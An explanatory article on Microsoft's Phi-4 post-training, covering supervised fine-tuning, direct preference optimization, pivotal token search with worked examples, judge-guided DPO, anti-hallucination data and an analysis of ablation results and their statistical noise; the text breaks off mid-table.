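# Phi-4's Post-Training and Pivotal Token Search

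## Phi-4 and its supervised fine-tuning

Phi-4 is a language model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Microsoft Research released it in December 2024 as the fourth generation of Phi, a series of small models that began in 2023. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model was trained. It learned to predict text in pretraining, and post-training turned it into an assistant. The post-training included a new method called pivotal token search (PTS), which looks for the single tokens on which the correctness of an answer depends. A token is a unit of text, either a word or part of a word, that a language model produces one at a time.

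Microsoft's model card, *phi-4*, gives 12 December 2024 as the release date. For the first few weeks, developers could use the model only through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI. The weights (the trained parameters) became downloadable on 8 January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources its Phi-4 small language model* (2025). A research license had looked likely in December, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024), but Microsoft chose the MIT license, which lets anyone modify the model and sell products built on it.

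Abdin and colleagues name three "core pillars" of their work: synthetic pretraining data written by language models, carefully filtered human writing for pretraining, and post-training. They say earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, meaning that they learned to reproduce what a larger model could already do. A model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. They claim that Phi-4 did surpass its teacher on science and mathematics questions, and they take this as evidence that their data generation and post-training "go beyond distillation".

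That claim, made in December 2024 about the models of that time, was narrow. The teacher is GPT-4 in the report's abstract but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in its introduction. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o scored higher on the other eleven benchmarks in the same comparison. Comparing finished models also doesn't show how much of the gain came from post-training and how much from better pretraining data.

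### What post-training adds

Phi-4 was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens to predict the next token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model with only this training, called a base model, treats an instruction as text to complete. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common in its training data. It also reproduces the patterns in that data indiscriminately, including falsehoods and abuse.

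Because Phi-4's base model followed instructions poorly, Abdin and colleagues evaluated it on some tests by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the candidate answers. On others, they put solved examples before the question, from one on a trivia test to eight on a set of grade-school math problems, so that the model had a pattern to continue. They used a different set of tests for the finished model, and their table of results across post-training starts after supervised fine-tuning, so there is no published figure for what supervised fine-tuning contributed by itself.

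Phi-4's post-training has three stages. The first is one round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts and good responses. The second is a round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The pairs in this round come from pivotal token search (PTS), and each output in a pair is a single token. The third is another round of DPO, on pairs of whole responses that GPT-4o scored. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) summarises the post-training of Phi-3, the previous generation, as SFT followed by DPO. Phi-4 kept those two steps and added the PTS round between them.

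Abdin and colleagues want an assistant "that users can safely interact with", and they credit the DPO data with improving mathematics, coding, reasoning, robustness and safety. The model card's list is slightly different and includes "precise instruction adherence" as well as safety. It also describes chat data meant to reflect human preferences on truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The mention of instruction adherence is in tension with the paper, where Abdin and colleagues concede that Phi-4 has trouble with strict instructions, such as a request for a table in a fixed layout. They explain that their synthetic data emphasised reasoning rather than instruction following.

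### The supervised fine-tuning stage

SFT uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, on different text. For a prompt *x* and a good response *y* made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. Lowering the loss makes the example response more probable, token by token.

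Phi-4's SFT stage used around 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining total. The learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was 10⁻⁶, one three-hundredth of its pretraining peak of 0.0003. With so little data and such small steps, SFT probably taught the model few new facts, but it could change which existing abilities the model used to respond to requests.

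The fine-tuning data covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, conversation, safety and "model identity", which presumably means questions about what the model is and who made it. Abdin and colleagues also added data in 40 languages, whereas the SFT mix for Phi-3 had started from English-only examples. Microsoft still states that Phi-4 "is not intended to support multilingual use" and warns of worse performance outside English. It puts multilingual text at about 8% of the overall training data.

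The team built the examples from user prompts, some taken from public datasets and some synthetic. They generated several responses to each prompt, and a language model evaluated them and picked the best. Selecting responses this way can make a training set better than the model that wrote it. Suppose a model solves a problem on 60% of its attempts. Four independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 97% of the time, since all four fail with probability 0.4⁴, or roughly 2.6%. A perfect judge would then select far better solutions than the model writes on average. A language model is an imperfect judge, however, and may pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one. It is hard to say how much the selection helped Phi-4, because Abdin and colleagues give neither the number of responses per prompt nor the name of the judging model.

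All the SFT data used a chat format called chatml. Each turn consists of an opening marker, the speaker's role (system, user or assistant), a separator, the text and a closing marker, in that order. The system turn gives standing instructions, such as to speak as a medieval knight. When someone uses the model, the software lays out the conversation in this format and stops just after the separator of a new assistant turn. The model still only predicts the next token, but training on 8 billion tokens of such text has made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Microsoft therefore recommends the chat format for prompts. The developers say they tuned Phi-4 to do its best on single questions, so multi-turn conversation was a lesser concern.

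Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the winning responses. Preference training also uses the losing ones, from which the model might learn what to avoid.

### Direct preference optimization

The older way to learn from preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This works but is complicated and expensive. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that needs neither the reward model nor the trial and error.

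The shortcut comes from a piece of algebra. Call the model in training the policy, π_θ, and call a frozen copy of the model from before this training the reference model, π_ref. The reference is normally the SFT model. If a policy earns as much reward as it can while paying a penalty of strength β for departing from the reference, then the best possible policy has a known form, and one can solve that form for the reward:

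$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right] + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

A response thus has a high implied reward if the policy has made it more probable than it was under the reference. The remaining step is a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(difference in reward). Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term that depends only on *x* cancels. Write *y*ʷ for the accepted response, *y*ˡ for the rejected one, and ρ(*y*) for the difference in square brackets, called the log-ratio because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The loss for a pair is then

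$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho(y^w) - \rho(y^l)\right]\right)$$

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the average speed of a train that covers 120 kilometres in an hour and a half. The accepted response divides distance by time and gets 80 km/h, while the rejected response multiplies them and gets 180. The calculation uses natural logarithms and sets β to 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Abdin and colleagues do not publish their value.

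| | Accepted response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −12 | −10 |
| Log-probability under the policy, after some training | −11 | −13 |
| Difference (log-ratio) | +1 | −3 |
| Difference times β | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The reference gives the wrong answer the higher probability, but this doesn't affect the loss, which measures only movement away from the reference. After some training, the margin between the two responses is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.599, the loss has fallen to 0.513. A larger β produces a larger margin from the same movement. At β = 0.5, the margin would be 2 and the loss 0.127, so β holds the policy near its starting point by leaving little loss for further movement to remove.

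The loss can fall even when the correct answer becomes less probable. If training had instead taken the accepted response from −12 *down* to −13 and the rejected one from −10 to −15, the log-ratios would be −1 and −5, the margin would again be 0.4, and the loss would again be 0.513. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can seriously damage a model. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more probable. Their responses were one token long, as they are in Phi-4's PTS round, so using short responses does not prevent the problem. The effect was worst for pairs of responses with similar meanings. It is unknown whether something similar happened in Phi-4, because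 Abdin and colleagues report benchmark scores but not the probabilities of accepted and rejected responses.

For Phi-4's designers the trouble with DPO lay elsewhere, in its treatment of long responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the loss out in this way, and each log-ratio becomes

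$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the accepted answer about the train is 40 tokens long, its log-ratio of +1 could come entirely from the token at which the solution commits to division, or from a gain of 0.025 on every token, including the opening pleasantries. The loss is the same in both cases. During training, the same factor scales the push on every token in the pair, upward for the accepted response and downward for the rejected one. How much each token moves then depends on its current probability. A token already at 0.95 hardly moves, while an unlikely one moves a lot, whether or not it helped make the answer right.

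Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO learns an implied reward for each token and can assign some credit within a response. That seems plausible over many varied pairs, where incidental differences in wording should tend to cancel out. Abdin and colleagues worried about the noise before it cancels out. A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, only a few of which decide whether it succeeds, but the DPO loss sums over all of them.

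## How pivotal token search works

Abdin and colleagues find the few tokens that decide a solution by measuring how each one changes the chance of a correct answer. They start from a prefix, which is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far, and have the model finish the response many times. Each completion is a rollout. The prefix's success probability, p(success), is the chance that a rollout from it ends in a correct answer, and they estimate it as the share of rollouts that are correct. A token is pivotal if adding it to the prefix raises or lowers p(success) by at least a set threshold, p_gap.

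### A worked solution

The "Phi-4 Technical Report" uses GPT-4o's solution to a MATH problem, rather than one by Phi-4, as its main illustration. The task is to find t in the cubic x³ + rx² + sx + t = 0, whose roots are a+b, b+c and c+a, where a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x² + 4x − 11 = 0. The roots of the first cubic multiply to −t, so a solver has to compute their product, −23, and then flip the sign to get t = 23.

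GPT-4o's probability of success, p(success), was 0.31 at the start. The team took one successful response, ran 529 rollouts after every token, and marked the two tokens that moved p(success) by 0.2 or more. The first was "negative", in a description of t as "the negative of the product of the roots". It raised p(success) from 0.42 to 0.93, though GPT-4o gave it a probability of only 0.31. The most likely token, at 0.66, was "product", which leaves out the minus sign. The second was "(a", which opened a formula a few words later and lowered p(success) from 0.95 to 0.71. GPT-4o gave it a probability of 0.12, against 0.88 for "t". A formula that begins with t has an obvious place for the minus sign, whereas one that begins with "(a" gives only the product and leaves the sign for later. GPT-4o did restore the sign in its last lines.

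The rollouts followed GPT-4o's own probabilities, so p(success) before a token is a weighted average over all possible next tokens. "Negative" contributes 0.31 × 0.93, or 0.29, of the 0.42. The other tokens, which have a combined probability of 0.69, contribute the remaining 0.13, so GPT-4o succeeded only about 19% of the time when it wrote one of them. The same calculation gives about 98% for the alternatives to "(a".

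If ordinary DPO used this solution as the accepted response in a pair, training would push up every token in it, including "(a", and would push the unlikely ones most. For a token with probability π, the push on its logit, the raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability, is proportional to 1 − π. This factor is 0.88 for "(a" and 0.69 for "negative", so the harmful token, "(a", would get the stronger push. Words such as "deal", "other" and "important" barely affected the answer, but they had probabilities of 0.1 or less, so their factors would be at least 0.9.

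This argument concerns a single pair, and averaging over many pairs would weaken it. By the figures above, "(a" begins about 9% of the correct continuations of its prefix and about 70% of the wrong ones, so ordinary DPO would learn to avoid "(a" given enough pairs that branch there. But two sampled solutions rarely share such a long prefix. Abdin and colleagues add that once two texts have diverged, comparing their next-token probabilities is "not very meaningful", and that the training signal should come from the first tokens after the split. PTS produces pairs that branch at a pivotal token and contain nothing after it.

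### The search

Running rollouts after every token is expensive, so PTS narrows down the location by repeated division:

1. Estimate p(success) at the start and end of a segment, beginning with the whole response.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than p_gap, or if the segment is a single token, stop dividing it.
3. Otherwise split the segment at the midpoint of its cumulative log-probability and repeat the procedure on each part.
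4. At the end, keep every single-token segment whose change is at least p_gap.

This invented example uses the earlier question about the train that travels 120 kilometres in an hour and a half. The response is "The speed is 120 / 1.5 = 80", counted here as eight tokens. p(success) is 0.50 before the response begins, and p_gap is 0.2.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability | p(success) after it |
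|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| speed | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| / | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Over the whole response, p(success) rises from 0.50 to 1.00, so the search splits the response after "is", where the running total of the third column is closest to half its final value. "The speed is" raises p(success) only from 0.50 to 0.52, so the search does not split it. "120 / 1.5 = 80" raises p(success) from 0.52 to 1.00, so the search splits it after "/". "120 /" raises p(success) from 0.52 to 0.92, so the search splits it into single tokens. "120" lowers p(success) by 0.02, and "/" raises it by 0.42. "1.5 = 80" raises p(success) from 0.92 to 1.00, a change below the threshold, so "/" is the only pivotal token.

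The search needed p(success) at only five of the nine positions, and at the last of these it just had to check the finished answer. It skips more positions in longer solutions. For a 300-token solution with one pivotal token, about ten estimates are enough if the splits are roughly even.

Abdin and colleagues don't explain why they split by log-probability instead of by number of tokens, but a likely reason is that a token the model was almost certain to write cannot be pivotal. Because p(success) before a token is an average over the possible next tokens, a token with probability π can change it by at most 1 − π. With p_gap at 0.2, only tokens with a probability of 0.8 or less can qualify. Near-certain tokens add almost nothing to the cumulative log-probability, so the split mainly divides up the uncertain tokens, which could be pivotal.

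### From pivotal tokens to preference pairs

Every estimate relies on an oracle, a check that decides whether an answer is correct. For mathematics the oracle compares the answer with a known solution, and for code it can be a thorough test suite. This restricts PTS to tasks with checkable answers. An oracle that checks only the final answer will also accept a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

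The team kept only questions with p(success) between 0.2 and 0.8, reasoning that pivotal tokens are rare when a task is very easy or very hard. The weighted-average property supports this. In a response that the model samples itself, changes in p(success) average zero at each step, so their squares sum on average to the variance of the final outcome, p(1 − p). The expected number of pivotal tokens per response is therefore at most p(1 − p)/p_gap². With p_gap at 0.2, this limit is 6.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, 4 at either edge of the filter, and 0.25 for a question it gets right 1% or 99% of the time.

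To make a preference pair, Abdin and colleagues use the prefix just before a pivotal token as the prompt. The accepted response is one token that raises p(success), and the rejected response is one token that lowers it. They found it effective to draw both tokens from the rollouts that the search had already sampled from that prefix. In the train example, the prefix would end with "120", the accepted token would be "/", and the rejected token might be "×". A correct solution can also contain a token that gets rejected. In GPT-4o's solution, "(a" would be the rejected token and "t" could be the accepted one.

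### The loss for a single token

With one-token responses the DPO loss becomes much simpler. Abdin and colleagues do not write this out, but it follows from the general loss in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Let *c* be the shared prefix, *a* the accepted token, *r* the rejected token and *z* a logit. The softmax function gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) = z_a - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula for *r* contains the same sum, because the prefix is the same, so the sum cancels when one subtracts the two log-probabilities. It cancels for the reference model too, and the loss is

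$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[(z_a - z_r) - (z_a^{\text{ref}} - z_r^{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The derivative of the loss is −βσ(−m) with respect to *z*ₐ, +βσ(−m) with respect to *z*ᵣ, and zero for every other logit. Training therefore pushes the accepted logit up and the rejected one down by equal amounts, regardless of the two tokens' probabilities. With β = 0.1, each push is 0.05 at the start of training. In whole-response DPO, the softmax sums no longer cancel once the two texts diverge, because every later token has a different prefix.

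Training on a one-token pair also changes the logits of other tokens, because all the logits come from shared parameters. The accepted token can therefore become less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement, which couldn't happen if only the pair's two logits changed. A model computes each logit by comparing an internal vector for the prefix with a vector for the token. Razin and colleagues show, in a simplified model of training, that a pair moves the prefix vector in the direction of the accepted token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way, sometimes enough to make the accepted token less probable.

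### A rejected token need not be an error

One of Phi-4's training pairs comes from a problem about the equation 1/(2x) = (r − x)/7. The prefix ends with "First, clear the fractions by". The accepted continuation is "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one is "multiplying both sides by", though the pair contains only the first token of each. Both methods are valid, but Abdin and colleagues explain that cross-multiplying was more reliable for the model, and that pivotal tokens often lead "down a less advantageous path" without being mistakes.

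Another pair comes from a Python function that reorders a list so that each number is either double the previous one or a third of it. The code has just tested for doubling and opened a bracket for the alternative. The accepted token, "other", begins a test for divisibility by three. The rejected token, "num", begins "num * 2" and seems to return to doubling, so this one may well be a real error. There are no published success probabilities for either pair, so it is impossible to tell how much the choices mattered.

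*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, also found that decisive tokens often differ from visible errors. It sampled 64 rollouts after each token in incorrect solutions by Llama-3-8B, looking for the first token after which no rollout succeeded and the success rate stayed below 5% from then on. In one example this critical token was "owed", where "paid" would often have led to the right answer. The critical token differed from the error marked by human annotators in 65 of 100 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 87 of 100 solutions to MATH problems. On MATH it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times, so some solutions were doomed before any visible mistake, while others could still recover from one. When the critical token was blocked and the model had to choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

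The dataset for Phi-4's PTS round contained about 250,000 pairs, and mathematics made up less than a third of it.

| Data | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General multiple-choice questions | 132,859 | 53% |
| Mathematics | 76,552 | 31% |
| C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust | 21,806 | 9% |
| Python | 16,080 | 6% |
| Safety and unknown answers | 3,000 | 1% |

The filter is weak on multiple-choice questions, which make up a large share of the questions. With four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, enough to pass the 0.2 cutoff. A pivotal token on such a question might steer the model to the right letter without improving its reasoning. It is unclear how often this happened.

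### What the search can miss or get wrong

Abdin and colleagues state that the search "only finds pivotal tokens" and that it finds all of them if p(success) is nearly monotone, meaning it moves mostly in one direction over the solution. Both statements hold if the estimates of p(success) are exact.

The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. Suppose p(success) is 0.50 before a three-token segment, then 0.50, 0.80 and 0.52 after each token. The second token raises it by 0.30 and the third lowers it by 0.28, so both are pivotal at a threshold of 0.2. But the search doesn't divide the segment further, because p(success) changes by only 0.02 across it. GPT-4o's solution nearly has this problem. A segment from just before "negative" to just after "(a" would go from 0.42 to 0.71, so with p_gap at 0.3 the search would skip it and miss a jump of 0.51. Such misses reduce the amount of training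 data but don't add bad pairs to it.

Sampling error can produce bad preference pairs. The standard error of a success probability *p* estimated from *n* rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large.

| Rollouts per estimate | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error of a difference | Chance that a token with no effect appears to change p(success) by 0.2 |
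|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.088 | about 3% |
| 529 | 0.022 | 0.031 | below one in a billion |

Both pivotal tokens in GPT-4o's solution are therefore certainly real. With 64 rollouts, some false positives would get through, because a single bad estimate creates an apparent jump on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The search reuses its stored estimates, so it can narrow down to a non-pivotal token next to the bad estimate. New estimates along the way offer some protection, since each must also differ from the bad one by at least p_gap for the search to reach that token.

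### Precursors and cost

Before Phi-4, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to produce the correct answer. They sampled eight completions after each step and labelled the step either by whether any of them reached the correct answer or by the share that did. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

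Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation needed for labelling by using a binary search to find the first mistake. If any of eight rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution succeeded, they treated the first half as sound and searched the second. If none succeeded, they searched the first half. For a solution of M steps, with k rollouts from each point checked, the work grows with k log M instead of kM. They also kept old rollouts and started new searches from them. With the same amount of computation, they collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step.

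PTS applies a similar search to tokens and turns the results directly into DPO pairs, with no reward model. It needs more precise estimates than the search by Luo and colleagues because it has to measure how much a token changes the probability of success. Their search only had to distinguish some success from none, which eight rollouts can often do. With eight rollouts per estimate, a token that leaves the probability of success unchanged at 0.5 would appear to cross a threshold of 0.2 about 45% of the time.

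Lin and colleagues also trained with DPO but judged that rollouts required too much computation for a full dataset. Checking every token took about 581,000 extra tokens per GSM8K response and 7.6 million per MATH response. They instead fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then flagged tokens to which the second copy assigned a much higher probability than the first. They gave extra weight to tokens in rejected responses only, because they feared that encouraging particular tokens in correct responses would penalise other valid ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) swaps in alternative tokens and then continues with the most likely token at each step. Abdin and colleagues see it as an advantage that PTS measures p(success) directly and supplies both accepted and rejected tokens. One-token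 pairs also lessen the concern about penalising valid alternatives, since only the rejected token gets a direct downward push.

Abdin and colleagues do not disclose how much computing power they used to build the dataset, the value of p_gap or the number of rollouts per estimate. The threshold of 0.2 and the 529 rollouts come from the GPT-4o illustration. They also don't say how many questions they searched or how they chose among several candidate tokens. As a rough estimate, if each solution had 300 tokens, yielded one pair and required ten estimates, with 64 rollouts per estimate and an average of 150 tokens per rollout, producing the pairs would take about 24 billion generated tokens, three times the size of the SFT dataset.

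## The second preference round and the measured gains

PTS works only on questions with checkable answers, which excludes many common requests, such as those for advice or a summary. Phi-4's last training stage, judge-guided DPO, covers these requests by comparing whole responses and using a language model as the judge in place of the oracle.

Abdin and colleagues took prompts from public instruction datasets and added some about safety. They collected responses from GPT-4o, the older GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4, paired them, and had GPT-4o compare the responses in each pair. GPT-4o first had to list the faults of each response and classify them as gaps in comprehension, logical errors, factual errors or matters of style. It then rated each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, style and detail.

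The accepted response was the one with the higher accuracy score or the higher average of the three scores. Judging by the names of the datasets, accuracy decided 532,000 pairs and the average decided 266,000. A response that scores 5 for accuracy but 2 for style and detail would beat one that scores 4 on everything under the accuracy rule, but lose to it under the average rule. Another 43,842 pairs dealt with safety and unknown answers, for a total of about 842,000, more than three times as many as in the PTS round.

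The judging prompt contains no reference solution, so the accuracy score reflects only GPT-4o's judgment of what is correct. GPT-4o may well reject the right answer to a problem it cannot solve. The round also compares whole responses, which brings back the noise that PTS was designed to avoid. When GPT-4o's own response beats Phi-4's, training pushes Phi-4 towards GPT-4o's text, which is close to distillation.

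### Training the model to decline

SFT and both DPO rounds included some data to reduce hallucination, the confident invention of facts. Without this data, Phi-4 almost never responded that it didn't know. For example, it would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player.

The team started from trivia questions and had Phi-4 answer each one several times to estimate how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and an unanswerable variant with its own refusal. A question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic could become one about an invented person named Edgar Greenwood. The SFT examples used the correct answer if Phi-4 was usually right and the refusal if it was usually wrong. For the unanswerable variants, they always used the refusal.

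The DPO pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal if Phi-4 sometimes answered the question correctly, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it sometimes answered incorrectly. Many questions would meet both conditions, which puts correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last.

These pairs contained only the first five tokens of each response. Abdin and colleagues don't explain why, but five tokens are usually enough to tell a refusal from an attempt to answer, and the rest would mostly add noise. However, if a correct and a wrong answer both begin "The treaty was signed in", they look identical because the year comes after the cut. One of the two pairs for that question would then train the model to attempt an answer, and the other would train it to refuse.

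This training lowered Phi-4's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Abdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that always guesses and gets 6% right and 94% wrong. Both shares are 6%, so F1 is 6%. If the model gets 3% right and 3% wrong after training and declines the other 94%, F1 is 2 × 0.03 × 0.5 / (0.03 + 0.5), or a little under 5.7%. The score drops slightly even though the share of questions answered wrongly falls from 94% to 3% and half of the attempted answers are now right.

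Phi-4 scored 3.7 on SimpleQA after SFT and 3.0 at the end of post-training. The base model had scored higher than the 5.4 of Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size, so most of the fall came during SFT. Abdin and colleagues found that Phi-4 declined more of the questions as post-training went on, which supports their view that its behaviour improved. But the finished model still sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible name.

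### What each round contributed

Abdin and colleagues measured the effect of each DPO round with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. They compared four versions of the model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT | SFT + PTS round | SFT + judge-guided round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
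| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MGSM | Grade-school mathematics in several languages | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval+ | HumanEval with stricter checks | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
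| DROP | Reasoning about a passage of text | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests, scored by a GPT-4 model | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's internal mix of tasks | 48.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 56.2 |

On GPQA, the two rounds together added 8.8 points to the SFT model's score. The PTS round alone added 6.3 and the judge-guided round alone added 5.1. These sum to 11.4, so their gains partly overlap. Using both rounds added 3.7 points over judge-guided DPO alone, which is the relevant gain for a developer who already uses that method.

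| Benchmark | Gain from both rounds over SFT | Gain from adding PTS to the judge-guided round | Gain from adding the judge-guided round to PTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | +18.7 | +5.6 | +8.9 |
| GPQA | +8.8 | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | +8.5 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| PhiBench | +8.0 | +3.2 | +1.7 |
| HumanEval+ | +4.9 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| MATH | +3.3 | +2.8 | −0.1 |
| DROP | −7.3 | +3.7 | −10.6 |

Abdin and colleagues conclude that PTS is most useful for reasoning-heavy tasks, naming GPQA and MATH, and that judge-guided DPO is particularly useful for ArenaHard. The MATH results fit this conclusion best, since the judge-guided round added only 0.5 points alone and nothing on top of the PTS round. GPQA fits less well, because the judge-guided round alone produced more than half of the total gain. PTS also added more points on ArenaHard than on any other benchmark, both alone (9.8) and on top of the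 judge-guided round (5.6), perhaps because many ArenaHard requests are technical.

The Phi-4 Technical Report also calls the two rounds complementary. This is broadly right, since the model trained with both rounds scores highest of the four on six benchmarks, including GPQA and ArenaHard. MATH is an exception, because the whole gain there came from PTS.

Besides SimpleQA, scores fell clearly on DROP and IFEval, while MGSM slipped by only 0.2. DROP rose to 86.1 with PTS alone but fell to 71.8 with the judge-guided round alone, and the finished model, trained with both, scored only 75.5. These scores come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, where F1 for DROP measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference, so a correct answer can lose points for being long. GPT-4o rated responses for detail, so the judge-guided round may have made Phi-4 wordier. Abdin and colleagues dismiss the DROP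 score as "reductive", but they offer no other measure to show that reading comprehension had not declined. IFEval fell from 66.2 to 63.0 with either round or both, which is consistent with their concession that Phi-4 has trouble following strict instructions.

The ablation also bears on the claim that Phi-4 surpassed its teacher. The Phi-4 Technical Report lists GPT-4o at 74.6 on MATH, and Phi-4 scored 77.1 after SFT, before any preference training. On GPQA, the SFT model trailed GPT-4o by 47.3 to 50.6, but either DPO round alone was enough to put Phi-4 ahead. The size of the GPQA lead depends on the version of GPT-4o. OpenAI reports scores between 46.0 and 53.1 for three versions released in 2024, and the finished Phi-4 beats them all, with a narrowest margin of three points.

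### How much of the gain could be noise

Abdin and colleagues published error bars for Phi-4's results on a November 2024 mathematics competition, but not for the ablation. A month before their report, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had recommended that developers publish standard errors for their scores and for the differences between models.

Without error bars, the noise has to be estimated with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two similar models is usually about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. Phi-4's developers used GPQA Diamond, a subset with 198 questions according to the *GPQA* page in Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of AI tests. At an accuracy of 54%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The 3.7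 points that PTS adds to the judge-guided round are barely more than that, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

This estimate assumes that each model answered each question once. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 47.3%, 52.4% or 53.6%, so those scores must be averages over repeated runs, and the estimate probably overstates the noise. Averaging reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang found that the varying answers usually contribute more. If that holds here, averaging over many runs would bring the standard error below 2.5 points. The gap would then be at least 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold of two. The research organisation Epoch AI has standard errors of 2 to 3 points in its own GPQA Diamond evaluations. It measured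 56% for the finished Phi-4, which supports the final score but not the scores of the other three versions.

The MATH gain is more certain. The benchmark's full test set has 5,000 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 2.8-point gain from PTS is nearly five standard errors. If the team instead used MATH-500, the smaller set that OpenAI adopted for its newer models, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the gain much less certain. MMLU-Pro has around 12,000 questions, so its 3.2-point gain is also unlikely to be due to chance. HumanEval has only 164 questions, so the 1.1 points that PTS added amount to about two questions.

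Adding PTS to the judge-guided round raised the score on ten of the twelve benchmarks, left IFEval unchanged and lowered only MGSM, by 0.9. Noise alone would rarely produce such one-sided results, even allowing for overlap between some benchmarks. But these calculations leave out another source of noise, the random seed used in training. Different seeds can produce different scores, and Abdin and colleagues don't mention repeating any of the training runs.

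### The missing comparison

Even if PTS training certainly made Phi-4 better, the ablation could not tell us whether single-token pairs were the reason. The two DPO rounds differ in almost everything:

| | PTS round | Judge-guided round |
|---|---|---|
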